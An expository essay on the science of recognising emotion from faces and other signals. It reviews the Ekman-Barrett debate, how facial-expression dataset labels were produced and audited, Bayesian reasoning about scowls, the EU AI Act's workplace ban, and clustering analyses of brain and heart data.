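It is harder to say what the Fore perceived in the faces. Russell's minimal universality suggests that they could have chosen by pleasantness and arousal alone. In one comparison, 92 adults heard the fear story and saw a fearful, an angry and a disgusted face, and 64% pointed to the fearful one. All three faces are unpleasant. If arousal let people rule out disgust, they would be choosing between two agitated faces and would be right about half the time. A result as high as 64% would then occur by chance only about once in 200 tries, so the Fore probably saw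 more than pleasantness and arousal. What they saw may not have been fear, though, because the story has someone looking hard at a pig, and wide eyes suit looking. Likewise, one version of the anger story describes a man who is "about to fight", and a person could match that to a scowl without thinking of anger as an inner state.

Most of the stories also named the emotion, so they supplied the concept. In an earlier study, from 1969, Ekman's team had asked people to match faces to emotion words, and the Fore did much worse. Among those who used the Fore language, 56% chose anger for the sad faces. Ekman writes that real evidence against universality would be majorities in two cultures choosing different emotions for the same face. He says this never happened in the 21 literate countries, but it did happen among these Fore participants. He would presumably explain that word lists don't suit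 people who can't read, which is why he adopted the stories. He may be right, but the strongest agreement came from the method that gave participants the most information about what to look for.

People can learn the answers from the choice task itself. Russell found that after children and adults had matched several standard faces to standard words, they would assign a made-up word, "pax", to an unfamiliar face by elimination. Barrett describes a study in which Americans, Chinese participants and Hadza hunter-gatherers from Tanzania matched invented vocal sounds to emotions for which they had no word. They scored about as high as participants in studies that other researchers had taken as evidence of universal recognition. Barrett's criticism applies most clearly to later studies that presented all the trials for one emotion together. It is uncertain whether it explains much of the Fore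 result.

### Sorting faces into piles

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested how people group facial expressions without using stories. Their analysis included 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders from two remote villages in north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each person received 36 photographs of six African American men and women posing happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and neutral faces. Half of each group sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, after being told that everyone in a pile should be feeling the same emotion. The other half heard words for the five emotions and for neutral in their own language, both before and during the sorting.

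In the free sorts, Americans separated the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but put the sad and disgusted ones together. The Himba separated the smiling, wide-eyed and, mostly, the neutral faces, but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When asked what was in the piles, Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words, such as "sadness", and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something (2.4 on average, against 0.8 for the Americans).

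Hearing the words brought the Americans' groups into line with all six categories. Among the Himba, only the smiling and wide-eyed faces formed clean groups. Gendron and colleagues also scored how consistently people kept faces of one kind together, and the Himba averaged 50% against the Americans' 67%. Across both cultures, the words raised this score only from 54% to 59%, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of the words is therefore clearer in the groupings than in the overall score. The researchers acknowledge that the Herero words may also be poor equivalents of the English ones, or recent borrowings.

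Gendron and colleagues conclude that the Himba sorted the photographs by action, while the Americans also sorted by emotion. To test this, they asked people in North America to rate every photograph for actions, such as smiling or scowling, and for emotions. They then calculated how much the emotion ratings explained about the sorting beyond what the action ratings explained. The emotion ratings explained a further 2% to 11% of the variation along each dimension for Americans sorting freely, and a further 6% to 12% for the Himba. Only two of the American figures and none of the Himba ones were statistically significant, but the Himba figures are no smaller, so this analysis does little to show that the two groups sorted differently. The names people gave their piles are better evidence of that difference.

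The wide-eyed pile is ambiguous too, because the set had no surprised faces, so the study couldn't have detected the confusion of fear with surprise that Ekman found among the Fore. The smiling faces were the only pleasant ones, so anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant could have grouped them. Still, the free sorts are strong evidence against the idea that everyone sees the same six categories in a face without prompting. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in Tanzania that used similarly open methods and also found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

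Ekman and Keltner publicly answered this line of argument in a reply to a newspaper article by Barrett. They say she overlooks the difference between faces selected using theory and unselected faces, and that agreement is strong for the selected ones. The Himba study used photographs from standard research sets, and American raters mostly judged them to show the intended emotions, so this answer doesn't obviously fit that study. Their other evidence is more relevant. Keltner and Jonathan Haidt let people in rural India and the United States describe faces in their own words, and again found agreement. Ekman and Friesen filmed Japanese and American viewers, who showed the predicted expressions in private and differed only in public.

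Ekman explains many cultural differences by "display rules" about when to hide or exaggerate feelings. Russell objects that such rules can rescue the theory from any result. If happy people don't smile, for example, a defender can say that a rule stopped them. The filming study bears on this objection, because the claim becomes testable if a researcher predicts beforehand that the rule will apply in company but not in private. People's expressions in private could then contradict it.

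### Are the two camps studying the same thing?

In the blog post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Steven Byrnes argues that each side has mainly refuted a position the other doesn't hold. Situations and facial expressions are linked across cultures, but imperfectly. There would be no link if expressions were purely social conventions, and a perfect one if everyday emotion concepts corresponded one-to-one with innate programmes of behaviour. Both camps can therefore study a remote society and conclude that they were right.

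Byrnes's point about method is a good one. A test that explains "anger" through stories and then asks which face fits can refute the view that expressions are arbitrary, since anything above chance will do. It can't show that participants already had a concept like the English one. A sorting test can show that they don't spontaneously divide faces as English speakers do. But people who sort differently may still produce the same faces in the same circumstances, or recognise them when asked. The Fore and Himba results are therefore compatible: somebody could match a scowl to a story about a fight and still put scowls in a pile with pouts. (Byrnes describes the Himba task as sorting without further instructions, which would let participants group faces by age or looks. In fact the researchers asked them to sort by feeling, and corrected those who sorted by person, so the test was fairer than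 his description suggests.)

Byrnes distinguishes innate behaviours from emotion concepts. The innate behaviours include vomiting, laughing and the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth. He attributes these to groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Emotion concepts, in his account, are learned and stored in the cortex. He thinks Ekman is mostly talking about the innate behaviours and Barrett about the learned concepts.

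Byrnes compares this with anatomy. Speakers of one Amazonian language have a word for the hand, as English speakers do, but they also have a word, "eeja", for a stretch of the middle of the back, and one for the bump at the base of the thumb, which English speakers rarely name. Nobody concludes that people in the Amazon have different backs or hands. Byrnes says anatomical concepts are an interesting subject, but a textbook on the bones of the hand would be infuriating if it kept returning to them.

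Barrett commented that the "classical view" in Byrnes's post was a caricature, because she also rejects weaker claims than the one he attributes to her opponents. Byrnes added a note to this effect and said that it changed nothing else in the post. But the dispute seems to be about the weaker claims, so I would expect her point to change more than that.

Barrett describes her opponents as holding that a face is usually a fairly good but imperfect guide to a person's emotion, with adjustments for context, and she asks how much variation that view can allow before it fails. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence, concludes that the predicted facial expressions accompany emotions more often than chance, but not reliably enough to identify the emotion from the face. Refuting the two extremes does not answer Barrett's question, which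 is one of degree.

Constructionists can also reject the comparison with anatomy, using an argument that Byrnes himself supplies. An emotion, unlike the base of a thumb, may change depending on what people call it. If people have learned from their culture that the bereaved become sleepy, they may well become sleepy when someone dies. Byrnes accepts that innate reactions train the brain's predictions and that the predictions in turn help to set off the reactions, but he still considers the reactions a separate subject. Barrett gives concepts a larger role. Byrnes quotes her as making them one of three ingredients of emotion, so an animal without emotion concepts would have no emotions.

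The loop gives an evaluator less reason to rely on agreement among self-reports, behaviour and bodily measurements, because a shared concept may have shaped all three. Their agreement would still show that members of this community have a state they call anger, and a feature could track that state well. But the agreement wouldn't show that people with other concepts have the same state.

### Choosing a target

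An evaluator has to choose what the feature should match before testing a model, but doesn't have to decide which psychological account of the concept is correct. There are at least four candidates: a prototype, a varied population of instances, one community's usage, and an underlying biological state.

A prototype of anger might be a person who scowls, shouts and wants to hit someone after an insult. Such cases are easy to collect, and people largely agree about them. An evaluator who chooses this target assumes that the clear cases represent the rest. That assumption is reasonable if Ekman is right about themes, because quieter anger should have the same core. But if Barrett is right, a feature that passes may match only a stereotype. Such a feature might be good enough for suggesting emojis, but it wouldn't be for deciding whether a customer is about to complain. For that, the evaluator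 would need to add cases that look like anger but aren't, such as someone scowling over a crossword.

A varied population includes both the man who missed the promotion and the shouting driver, so the evaluator has to sample situations widely and report results for each kind of case instead of one average. If 90% of the sample is loud anger and 10% is cold, a feature that catches every loud case and misses every cold one still finds 90% of the anger. An appraisal theorist would also test whether the feature responds less when the story is rewritten so that nobody was to blame for the lost promotion. Under Cowen and Keltner's account, the evaluator would need graded ratings, because a yes-or-no label loses the cases between anger and contempt. This target doesn't specify which instances belong to the population, so the evaluator has to decide that using people's own reports, other people's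 judgements or a theory.

One rule is to match a community's usage. The evaluator names the community, asks its members which cases they would call anger, and accepts their corrections. If communities disagree, the evaluator records the difference as a finding rather than treating one of them as wrong. A Himba participant who calls a pile of faces "laughing" hasn't made a mistake, and a feature that matches Bostonian usage may not match Himba usage. However, a match shows only that the model applies the word as those people do, and they might all be wrong about what somebody feels.

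The biological state is the most ambitious target. It would let an evaluator say that an infant or a dog is angry without asking whether it has the concept of anger, and Byrnes thinks this is close to what people ordinarily mean when they call a dog angry. He suggests defining emotional states by which hormones and which groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem are active. A commenter on his post replied that this is impractical without constant brain scans, and that "fear" covers both freezing and fleeing, which involve different bodily responses. Experts also disagree about what could be measured. Ekman and Keltner cite distinct patterns in the nervous system that accompany the classic expressions, while Russell says there is no agreed evidence for such signatures. An evaluator who chooses this target therefore relies on a disputed theory to define the correct answer, and can't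 get the missing measurements from labelled text or photographs.

For a model trained on text, a named community's usage is the most sensible target to start with, because text records usage. Claims about what people feel, or about a state that all humans share, need further evidence. The evaluator should write down the chosen target before seeing the results, because an evaluator who chooses afterwards could nearly always find a target that the feature matches. For example, a feature that misses cold anger fails against the varied population but passes against the prototype.

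## Checking what the labels in facial-expression datasets measure

An evaluator who has chosen a target still needs examples labelled with it. For emotion, the largest ready-made supply is photographs of faces labelled with words such as "angry". The label might record what the person felt, what somebody asked the person to act out, what a researcher typed into a search engine, or what a stranger thought of the face. A model that predicts one of these well may predict another badly, so it matters how the labels were assigned.

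### Faces posed on request

The Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset, or JAFFE, is one of the oldest and best documented of these datasets. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) describes how Lyons and two psychologists, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, made it in 1996. Ten volunteers at a Japanese university photographed themselves while watching their reflections in a half-reflecting sheet of plastic. The researchers gave them Japanese words for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and an expressionless face. They asked for three or four poses of each and didn't tell anyone which muscles to move. Sixty Japanese women then rated the photographs on a five-point scale for each of the six emotion words.

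Each photograph therefore has two kinds of label, the word given to the poser and the observers' ratings. On average, the observers' highest-rated word matched the requested one for 81% of the images. It matched for every happy pose but for only 25% of the fear poses, where guessing would give 17%. Observers rated surprise (31%) or disgust (28%) highest more often than fear in those poses. Judgments also differed between cultures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans saw anger in one of the anger poses. The dataset's accompanying file includes a warning that the labels record the requested expression and that every face mixes several expressions.

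Soon after JAFFE appeared, a computer-vision researcher trained a neural network on the requested labels, compared its accuracy with the observers' and concluded that it had exceeded human performance. Lyons objected that the network had been trained on the requested labels and the observers hadn't seen them. The training and test images also weren't separated by poser, so the network could be tested on women who had appeared in its training images. It had learned how these ten women posed when asked to show an emotion such as fear, which was a different task from the observers'.

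Another standard collection, CK+, extends an earlier set of about 500 short image sequences of 100 people aged 18 to 30, described in the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*. Trained coders had recorded the action units in each sequence, which are numbered movements of one or more facial muscles. When Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) extended the set, they pointed out in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* that its action-unit codes were well validated but its emotion labels weren't, because those labels recorded what the researchers had requested. They revised the labels by checking the coded movements against the ones expected for each emotion. The revised labels describe the faces better, but a person who expressed anger in an unexpected way would not be labeled as angry, so the dataset can't be used to test whether angry people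 make the expected face.

### Faces found by searching

Ten or even a hundred volunteers don't provide much variety, so in the 2010s researchers turned to the web. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the FER2013 dataset was built from searches that combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for age, gender and ethnicity. The team kept the first 1,000 results for each of nearly 600 search phrases. Human labellers then removed the images that seemed wrong, and the researchers sorted the search words into six emotions and neutral. The dataset has 35,887 small greyscale images, of which only 547 are labelled disgust. A label in FER2013 therefore means that a search using a word in that category returned the image and the labellers didn't reject it.

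People often fail to recover these labels. Goodfellow estimated human accuracy at about 65%, and the winning entry in a public competition reached 71.2%. An ensemble of networks trained only in their final layer scored 65.5%, about the same as the human estimate. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reports that a different pool of annotators scored 58.2%, although they could see their running score and adjust.

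The winning program may have matched the labels better than people did without being better at recognizing emotions. It had thousands of examples of how this particular procedure assigns labels, so it could use any regularities the search engine and the labellers had left in them. People asked to name an expression have no reason to learn those regularities.

Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, had the same images labelled again. For each face, ten paid taggers chose one of eight words, the earlier seven plus contempt. The researchers treated the majority choice of the ten as correct and checked how often a smaller group would have reached it. Groups of three did so 46% of the time, groups of five about 67%, and groups of seven more than 80%. A label from one or two people therefore depends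 a good deal on who was asked. Networks trained on the spread of votes did just over one percentage point better than a network trained on the majority word alone.

AffectNet is about ten times larger, and most of its labels do each record one person's judgment. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, sent 1,250 search phrases in six languages to three search engines. Twelve annotators hired at the University of Denver then labelled 450,000 images with one of eleven options: neutral, the six usual emotions, contempt, "none", "uncertain" and "non-face". Their labels usually differed from the emotion in the search phrase. Of the images returned for anger phrases, they labelled only 12% angry and nearly 30% happy.

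AffectNet's annotators chose an emotion category for each face and also marked its valence and arousal on a chart. If an annotator chose "happy" and then clicked on the unpleasant half of the chart, the software displayed a warning, which the annotator could override. The categories and valence scores therefore agree partly by design, and a model that reproduces both hasn't passed two independent tests.

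To measure agreement, Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators label each of 36,000 images. The two chose the same option for 60.7% of the images. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80%, and annotators often confused fear and surprise, as Ekman's Fore participants had. Annotators agreed more on valence than on arousal, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.57. *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), which collected new ratings, found the same pattern.

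The researchers used the double-labelled images as the test set, so they needed a single label for each image the annotators disagreed on. If one annotator had chosen the emotion in the original search phrase, which happened in 29.5% of the disagreements, that became the label. Otherwise the researchers picked one of the two answers at random. About 28% of the test labels were therefore picked at random (0.393 × 0.705). Even a program given both annotators' answers could be expected to match only half of those labels, which would limit its score over all eleven options to about 86%.

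More labels per image would remove most of this noise. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, collected about 40 labels for each of some 30,000 web images and used an algorithm to filter out unreliable labels. Their dataset, RAF-DB, gives a good estimate of what observers as a group see in a face. The extra labels also showed that everyday faces often combine emotions. But the labelers don't know the person and see only one photograph, so averaging their labels can't supply the information they all lack.

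For practical purposes, the web collections are still the better training material. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 datasets by training networks on each one and testing them on the others. Large web collections such as AffectNet and FER2013 tended to transfer better, despite their noisy labels, because the controlled sets vary so little. Good transfer shows that a network hasn't just learned one laboratory's lighting, but the labels could still be wrong, since annotators in different projects can share the same assumptions about faces.

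### How spontaneous are the web photographs?

Researchers describe AffectNet and RAF-DB as collections of faces "in the wild". Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked how many of the faces were posed. They sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, in equal numbers for each emotion label. A smile counted as posed if the lips curled and parted but the cheeks didn't rise. A face also counted as posed if it belonged to a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, if the background was one plain colour, or if the person looked straight at the camera under strong artificial light.

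By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample was posed (95% confidence interval 41% to 52%), as was 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample (30% to 40%). The method is rough, because people can raise their cheeks deliberately and many real smiles happen in front of plain walls. The figures also don't give the share of posed faces in the full datasets, because the sample was balanced across emotions and the full datasets contain mostly happy faces. Still, some of the criteria are hard to dispute, such as counting film actors as posed, and "in the wild" is clearly a better description of where the researchers found the pictures than of how people came to make the faces.

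The audit also tested for racial bias. Khan and Stinson took one leading model trained on each dataset and ran both on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs labelled by observers for race. They examined a sample of 2,650 predictions. Among faces that the models classified as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% of those labelled White were smiling. The figure was 33% for Black faces, 35.2% for Indian faces, 35.6% for East Asian faces and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces, and all four differences from White faces were statistically significant. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not. The gap was wider for neutral expressions, which made up 32.7% of the negative predictions for White faces and between 41.6% and 53.9% for every other group.

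Khan and Stinson conclude that the models are more likely to give negative labels to smiling people who aren't white. That is plausible, but their percentages measure the share of each group's negative predictions that are smiling faces. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces in every group. If one group's photographs include fewer real scowls, smiles will still make up a larger share of that group's negative predictions. A direct test would measure the percentage of smiling faces in each group that receive a negative label.

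The datasets give reason to expect bias. Only 4% of the audited training images showed people with the darkest skin tones. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) found demographic bias, most notably in race, in all four web collections it examined, and reports that some of the more accurate models were also among the less fair. Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model agrees with observers much more about some people's faces than about others'.

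### Three questions about a face

So far the labels have recorded requests, searches and opinions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists, too, have often confused these with feelings, by mixing up three different questions:

- **Production:** what do people's faces do when they feel something?
- **Accuracy:** how well can observers tell what a person feels from the face?
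- **Agreement:** what do observers think a face shows, whatever the person feels?

To study production or accuracy, a researcher needs some evidence of the feeling, such as the person's own report, a bodily measurement, or at least a record of what had just happened. A posed photograph has no feeling behind it to compare with the face. If 90% of observers call a posed scowl "angry", they have agreed with each other and with the person who asked for the pose, but they have not recognised anybody's anger. Dawel and colleagues point out that people also agree very well about emoticons.

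Many posed expressions look fake to observers. Dawel and colleagues took images from the four posed sets that psychologists use most and had 16 people rate each one, from completely fake to completely genuine. On average across the sets, the ratings leaned towards fake for 68% of the angry faces, 72% of the disgusted ones and 60% of the fearful ones, but for only 7% of the happy ones. These ratings are only observers' judgements, so they don't prove that the poses are inaccurate. But they do weaken the claim that a skilful pose reproduces the real expression, and with it the argument that recognising the pose shows an ability to recognise the emotion.

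The choice of pictures can reverse a result. In a study from the late 1970s that Dawel and colleagues describe, participants judged whether a person was expecting an electric shock. People with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than others when the expressions were posed and better when they were spontaneous. A researcher who used only the posed pictures would have reported a deficit in reading emotion.

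Even when an expression in a web collection is spontaneous, its label doesn't establish what the person felt. Someone pictured in AffectNet may have been furious, but nobody asked, and the annotators saw only the face. High accuracy on AffectNet or RAF-DB therefore means that a model's predictions match observers' judgments, while high accuracy on JAFFE's requested labels means that they match the words the posers were given. Neither figure measures how well the model detects emotion. Many engineers know this. Georgiou and colleagues define facial expression recognition as identifying what a face displays, and use a different term for inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion or pain, which usually takes other signals as well.

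Agreement with observers is still useful because people respond to the expressions they see. A program that predicts those responses could help an animator or warn someone that their passport photo looks hostile. Agreement also suits an evaluation whose target is a named community's usage, provided that the annotators belong to that community.

### How often the feeling comes with the face

A model that agrees perfectly with observers could still detect emotions well if observers are good at it and faces are informative. The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues examined whether they are. It covers adults in industrialised and small-scale societies, children, newborns and people blind from birth, and it evaluates the evidence by four criteria. Applied to anger and scowling, they are:

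- **Reliability:** people usually scowl when they are angry.
- **Specificity:** people seldom scowl when they aren't angry.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across situations, individuals and cultures.
- **Validity:** there is good evidence that the people counted as angry really were.

The researchers expected reliability to fall between chance and perfection, and they set numerical levels in advance. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) applied the same levels to photographs of actors. They give the levels as 20–39% for weak reliability, 40–69% for moderate and 70% or more for strong.

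By these standards, the usual six expressions fell short on both reliability and specificity, which is why the review concluded that a face doesn't identify an emotion. Observers' inferences from faces fell short too. The review contrasts this with the confidence of people who use the research. Microsoft, for example, advertised software that detected eight states, including neutral, and described them as universally communicated by particular expressions. (In 2022 the company announced that it would retire the feature.)

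The 70% level is open to question. It comes from studies in which people pick a word for a face, and there is no obvious reason a face must appear in 70% of angry episodes to be useful evidence. Doctors rely on many symptoms that are less common than that. A rare symptom can be very informative if it almost never has another cause. Whether this is true of a scowl depends on its specificity, which researchers have measured much less often.

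Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) estimated reliability directly in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The mean correlation between an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.31, so each accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of cases, near the bottom of the weak range. They concluded that the emotions don't reliably produce the expressions that basic emotion theory assigns to them.

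Witkower and colleagues (2023) argued in a comment, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, that the same figures support the opposite conclusion, because the association is clearly greater than zero and not small by the standards of psychology. Durán and Fernández-Dols stood by their conclusion in a rejoinder.

Much of this dispute depends on what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues are right if it means that the link is real and would turn up again in new studies. But a rate of 22% is far too low if it means that someone could count on seeing the face when the emotion occurs. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both sides, call the relationship greater than chance but weak and variable, which seems fair. The true rate could be higher, because laboratory studies often use film clips or mild provocations that may not make anybody very angry, but people outside the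 laboratory often have reasons to hide their anger.

### What a scowl tells an observer

Someone who sees a scowl wants to know how likely it is that the person is angry, which is not the same as how often angry people scowl. Bayes' rule connects the two, but it needs two further numbers. Assume that the predicted face appears in 5% of episodes without anger, for example when people concentrate or squint, and that people are angry in 10% of all episodes. Both figures are invented for illustration. Assume also that the average of 22% from the meta-analysis holds for anger. Out of 1,000 episodes, we would then expect:

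| | Predicted face | No predicted face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The face appears 67 times, and 22 of those people are angry:

*P*(anger | face) = (0.22 × 0.10) / (0.22 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.33

So seeing a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to about 33%. But a system that reported anger every time it detected a scowl would still be wrong about two times out of three, and it would miss 78 of the 100 angry people. Seeing no scowl lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to about 8%, so it is only weak evidence that someone isn't angry.

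The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers. If people who aren't angry make the face in only 1% of episodes, the probability rises to 71%. If they make it in 10%, the probability is 20%. If half of the people in front of the camera are angry, as might happen at a lost-luggage counter, and the other original figures stay the same, the probability is 81%.

A benchmark score would not reflect any of this uncertainty. A program could detect the predicted face perfectly, match every annotator's judgment that it looks angry, and still be wrong about two thirds of the people it labels angry.

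### The critics and the engineers

Some critics object to the assumptions behind the labels as well as the error rate. In their essay *Excavating AI*, which Lyons quotes, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen used JAFFE to show how a training set can carry hidden assumptions, including that emotions are valid visual categories, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that a person's face has a fixed relationship to their "true emotional state". In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford argues that an industry grew up around Ekman's ideas while scientists were still disputing them.

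Lyons answers that JAFFE was the wrong target. His team made the photographs to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, not to train emotion detectors. They never claimed that the photographs showed felt emotion, and they published observers' ratings along with a warning about the labels. His account of JAFFE's history is convincing. But the dataset became a popular benchmark, and many of its users kept the labels and ignored the warning. Lyons cautioned in 2007 that classifying expressions on benchmarks differs from recognising emotions. Some commercial products do rest on the assumptions that Crawford and Paglen describe, even if JAFFE's makers didn't hold them.

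*The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, 2021) argues more generally that every such system combines a theory of what emotions are with stand-in data, such as faces, voices or heart rates. It argues that engineers' methods can't be assumed to reveal the ground truth about emotion, and that different combinations of theory and data raise different ethical problems. For example, an employer who uses a system that treats a scowl as a sign of inner anger is making a claim the worker may be unable to contest, and the claim is smaller if the system treats the scowl as a signal the worker chose to send. Khan and Stinson recommend treating expressions as chosen signals, and Lyons turned long ago to designing interfaces that people control with deliberate facial movements.

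Engineers can answer part of this criticism, because a system doesn't have to rely on the face alone or give a yes-or-no answer. *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective* replaces the single label with graded ratings, in which nine annotators scored each of 1,000 faces for several emotions at once. A system can also report a 33% probability that someone is angry instead of simply labeling them angry. And it can use context, which acts like the change of base rate at the luggage counter. In 2007 Lyons doubted that programs could take context into account outside very restricted settings, but models that process images and text together can now at least use the surrounding scene.

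Several signals are also more informative than one. In the example, the predicted face is 4.4 times as common in angry episodes as in others. Suppose a tone of voice is equally informative, and is independent of the face within angry episodes and within the others. Observing both would raise the probability of anger from 10% to about 68%. Assuming independence probably overstates the gain, though, because somebody who wants to hide anger is likely to control face and voice together.

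The harder problem is obtaining the probabilities. To learn that a scowl plus a raised voice means anger 68% of the time, a system needs examples in which someone has established whether the person was angry. If its designers train it on annotators' opinions of video clips, the 68% is a prediction about the annotators. That prediction may be excellent, and adding context may bring it closer to what the annotators would think if they knew more. But improving the model can't show how often the annotators are wrong. Researchers need data like the physiological recordings and self-reports discussed earlier to measure that, and such data are much scarcer than photographs.

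### The European ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't apply to software that judges the tone of a written message.

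The Act's preamble gives scientific as well as ethical reasons for the ban. It says that the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations and even within one person, and it lists the main shortcomings of these systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond to three of the four criteria in the review by Barrett and colleagues. The same shortcomings would apply in a shop, so they can't explain why the ban covers only work and education. The preamble's reason for that is the imbalance of power in those settings, which makes an intrusive or discriminatory system harder to refuse.

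The Act also distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion. Software that registers a smile or a frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer what the person feels. Dawel and colleagues make a similar distinction between agreement and accuracy.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. Outside work and education, the Act permits most emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

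## Checking whether the categories appear when the labels are removed

People sort the examples in a labelled dataset before a model sees them, so a model that reproduces the labels may only be reproducing that sorting. Researchers can test whether the categories are also present in the measurements by analysing the same data twice. With emotion data, for example, they train a classifier on the labels and test it on examples it hasn't seen. Then they hide the labels, group the examples by similarity alone, and check whether the groups match the labels. If each emotion has a distinct pattern, both analyses should find it.

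### How a mixture model finds groups

One common way to group data is a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the data as points from several overlapping clouds, each shaped like a bell curve. The probability density of a measurement *x* is

*p*(*x*) = π<sub>1</sub>*N*(*x* | μ<sub>1</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>) + … + π<sub>K</sub>*N*(*x* | μ<sub>K</sub>, Σ<sub>K</sub>)

Here *N* is a bell curve, μ<sub>k</sub> is the centre of cloud *k*, Σ<sub>k</sub> is its spread, and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of the data that comes from it. The fitting program starts with a guess at the centres, spreads and shares, and calculates how likely each point is to have come from each cloud. It then adjusts them to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

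The researcher still has to choose *K*, the number of clouds. Adding clouds almost always improves the fit, even when the extra ones describe only noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore sets a price on complexity:

BIC = *q* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

*L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *n* is the number of data points and *q* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. The researcher fits the model with one cloud, two clouds and so on, and keeps the version with the lowest BIC. With 180 data points, ln *n* is about 5.2, so each extra quantity has to raise ln *L* by at least 2.6 to be worth including.

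### Brain scans, heartbeats and film clips

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) applied both approaches to three datasets. In the first, 16 people lay in a brain scanner and imagined themselves in spoken scenarios meant to make them happy, sad or afraid. Each person heard 30 scenarios per emotion, twice each, for a total of 180 trials. Some scenarios were deliberately atypical, such as those meant to evoke unpleasant happiness. A neural network trained on five of a person's six scanning runs identified the intended emotion in the remaining run 46.06% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%.

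The researchers reduced each scan to a few numbers and fitted a mixture model to cluster each person's trials. The best model by BIC had one cluster for eight people, two for six and three for two. The clusters mixed happy, sad and fearful trials and didn't follow the scenarios' valence or arousal. For half of the participants, the method found no groups, which is a weaker result than finding groups that contradict the labels. The labels weren't completely hidden, because the model let each cluster's share of the trials differ between the three emotions, but this should have made it easier to find clusters that matched the labels.

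Azari and colleagues also checked that their method could find categories in data that contained them. They generated artificial scans in which each emotion activated its own randomly placed brain regions, and added noise. The method found clusters in these scans, which the researchers scored by naming each cluster after its most common label and counting the trials that had that label. The score was 40% even with far more noise than real scans usually contain. But naming clusters afterwards inflates the score, and three random clusters of 60 trials would average about 38%. A bigger limitation is that emotion was the only systematic difference among the artificial scans. Real scans also vary with the wording of a scenario and how alert the person is, and these differences could easily be larger than the emotional ones.

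The heart measurements came from 46 people who wore sensors in daily life for 14 days. A phone app asked what they were feeling whenever their heartbeat changed a lot while they weren't moving. They answered in their own words, so no experimenter chose the labels. A network used six measures of the heart's activity to guess which of a person's three most common emotion words they had given, and it was right 47.1% of the time. Somebody who says "happy" half the time is easy to guess, so chance accuracy is higher than 33.3%. To account for this, the researchers retrained the network 1,000 times on shuffled labels, and the real accuracy fell within the top 5% of the results.

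An earlier analysis clustered the heart data using a mixture model that estimates the number of clusters as part of the fit instead of relying on BIC. The number varied from person to person. Typically, the same emotion word appeared in several clusters, and a single cluster contained several words.

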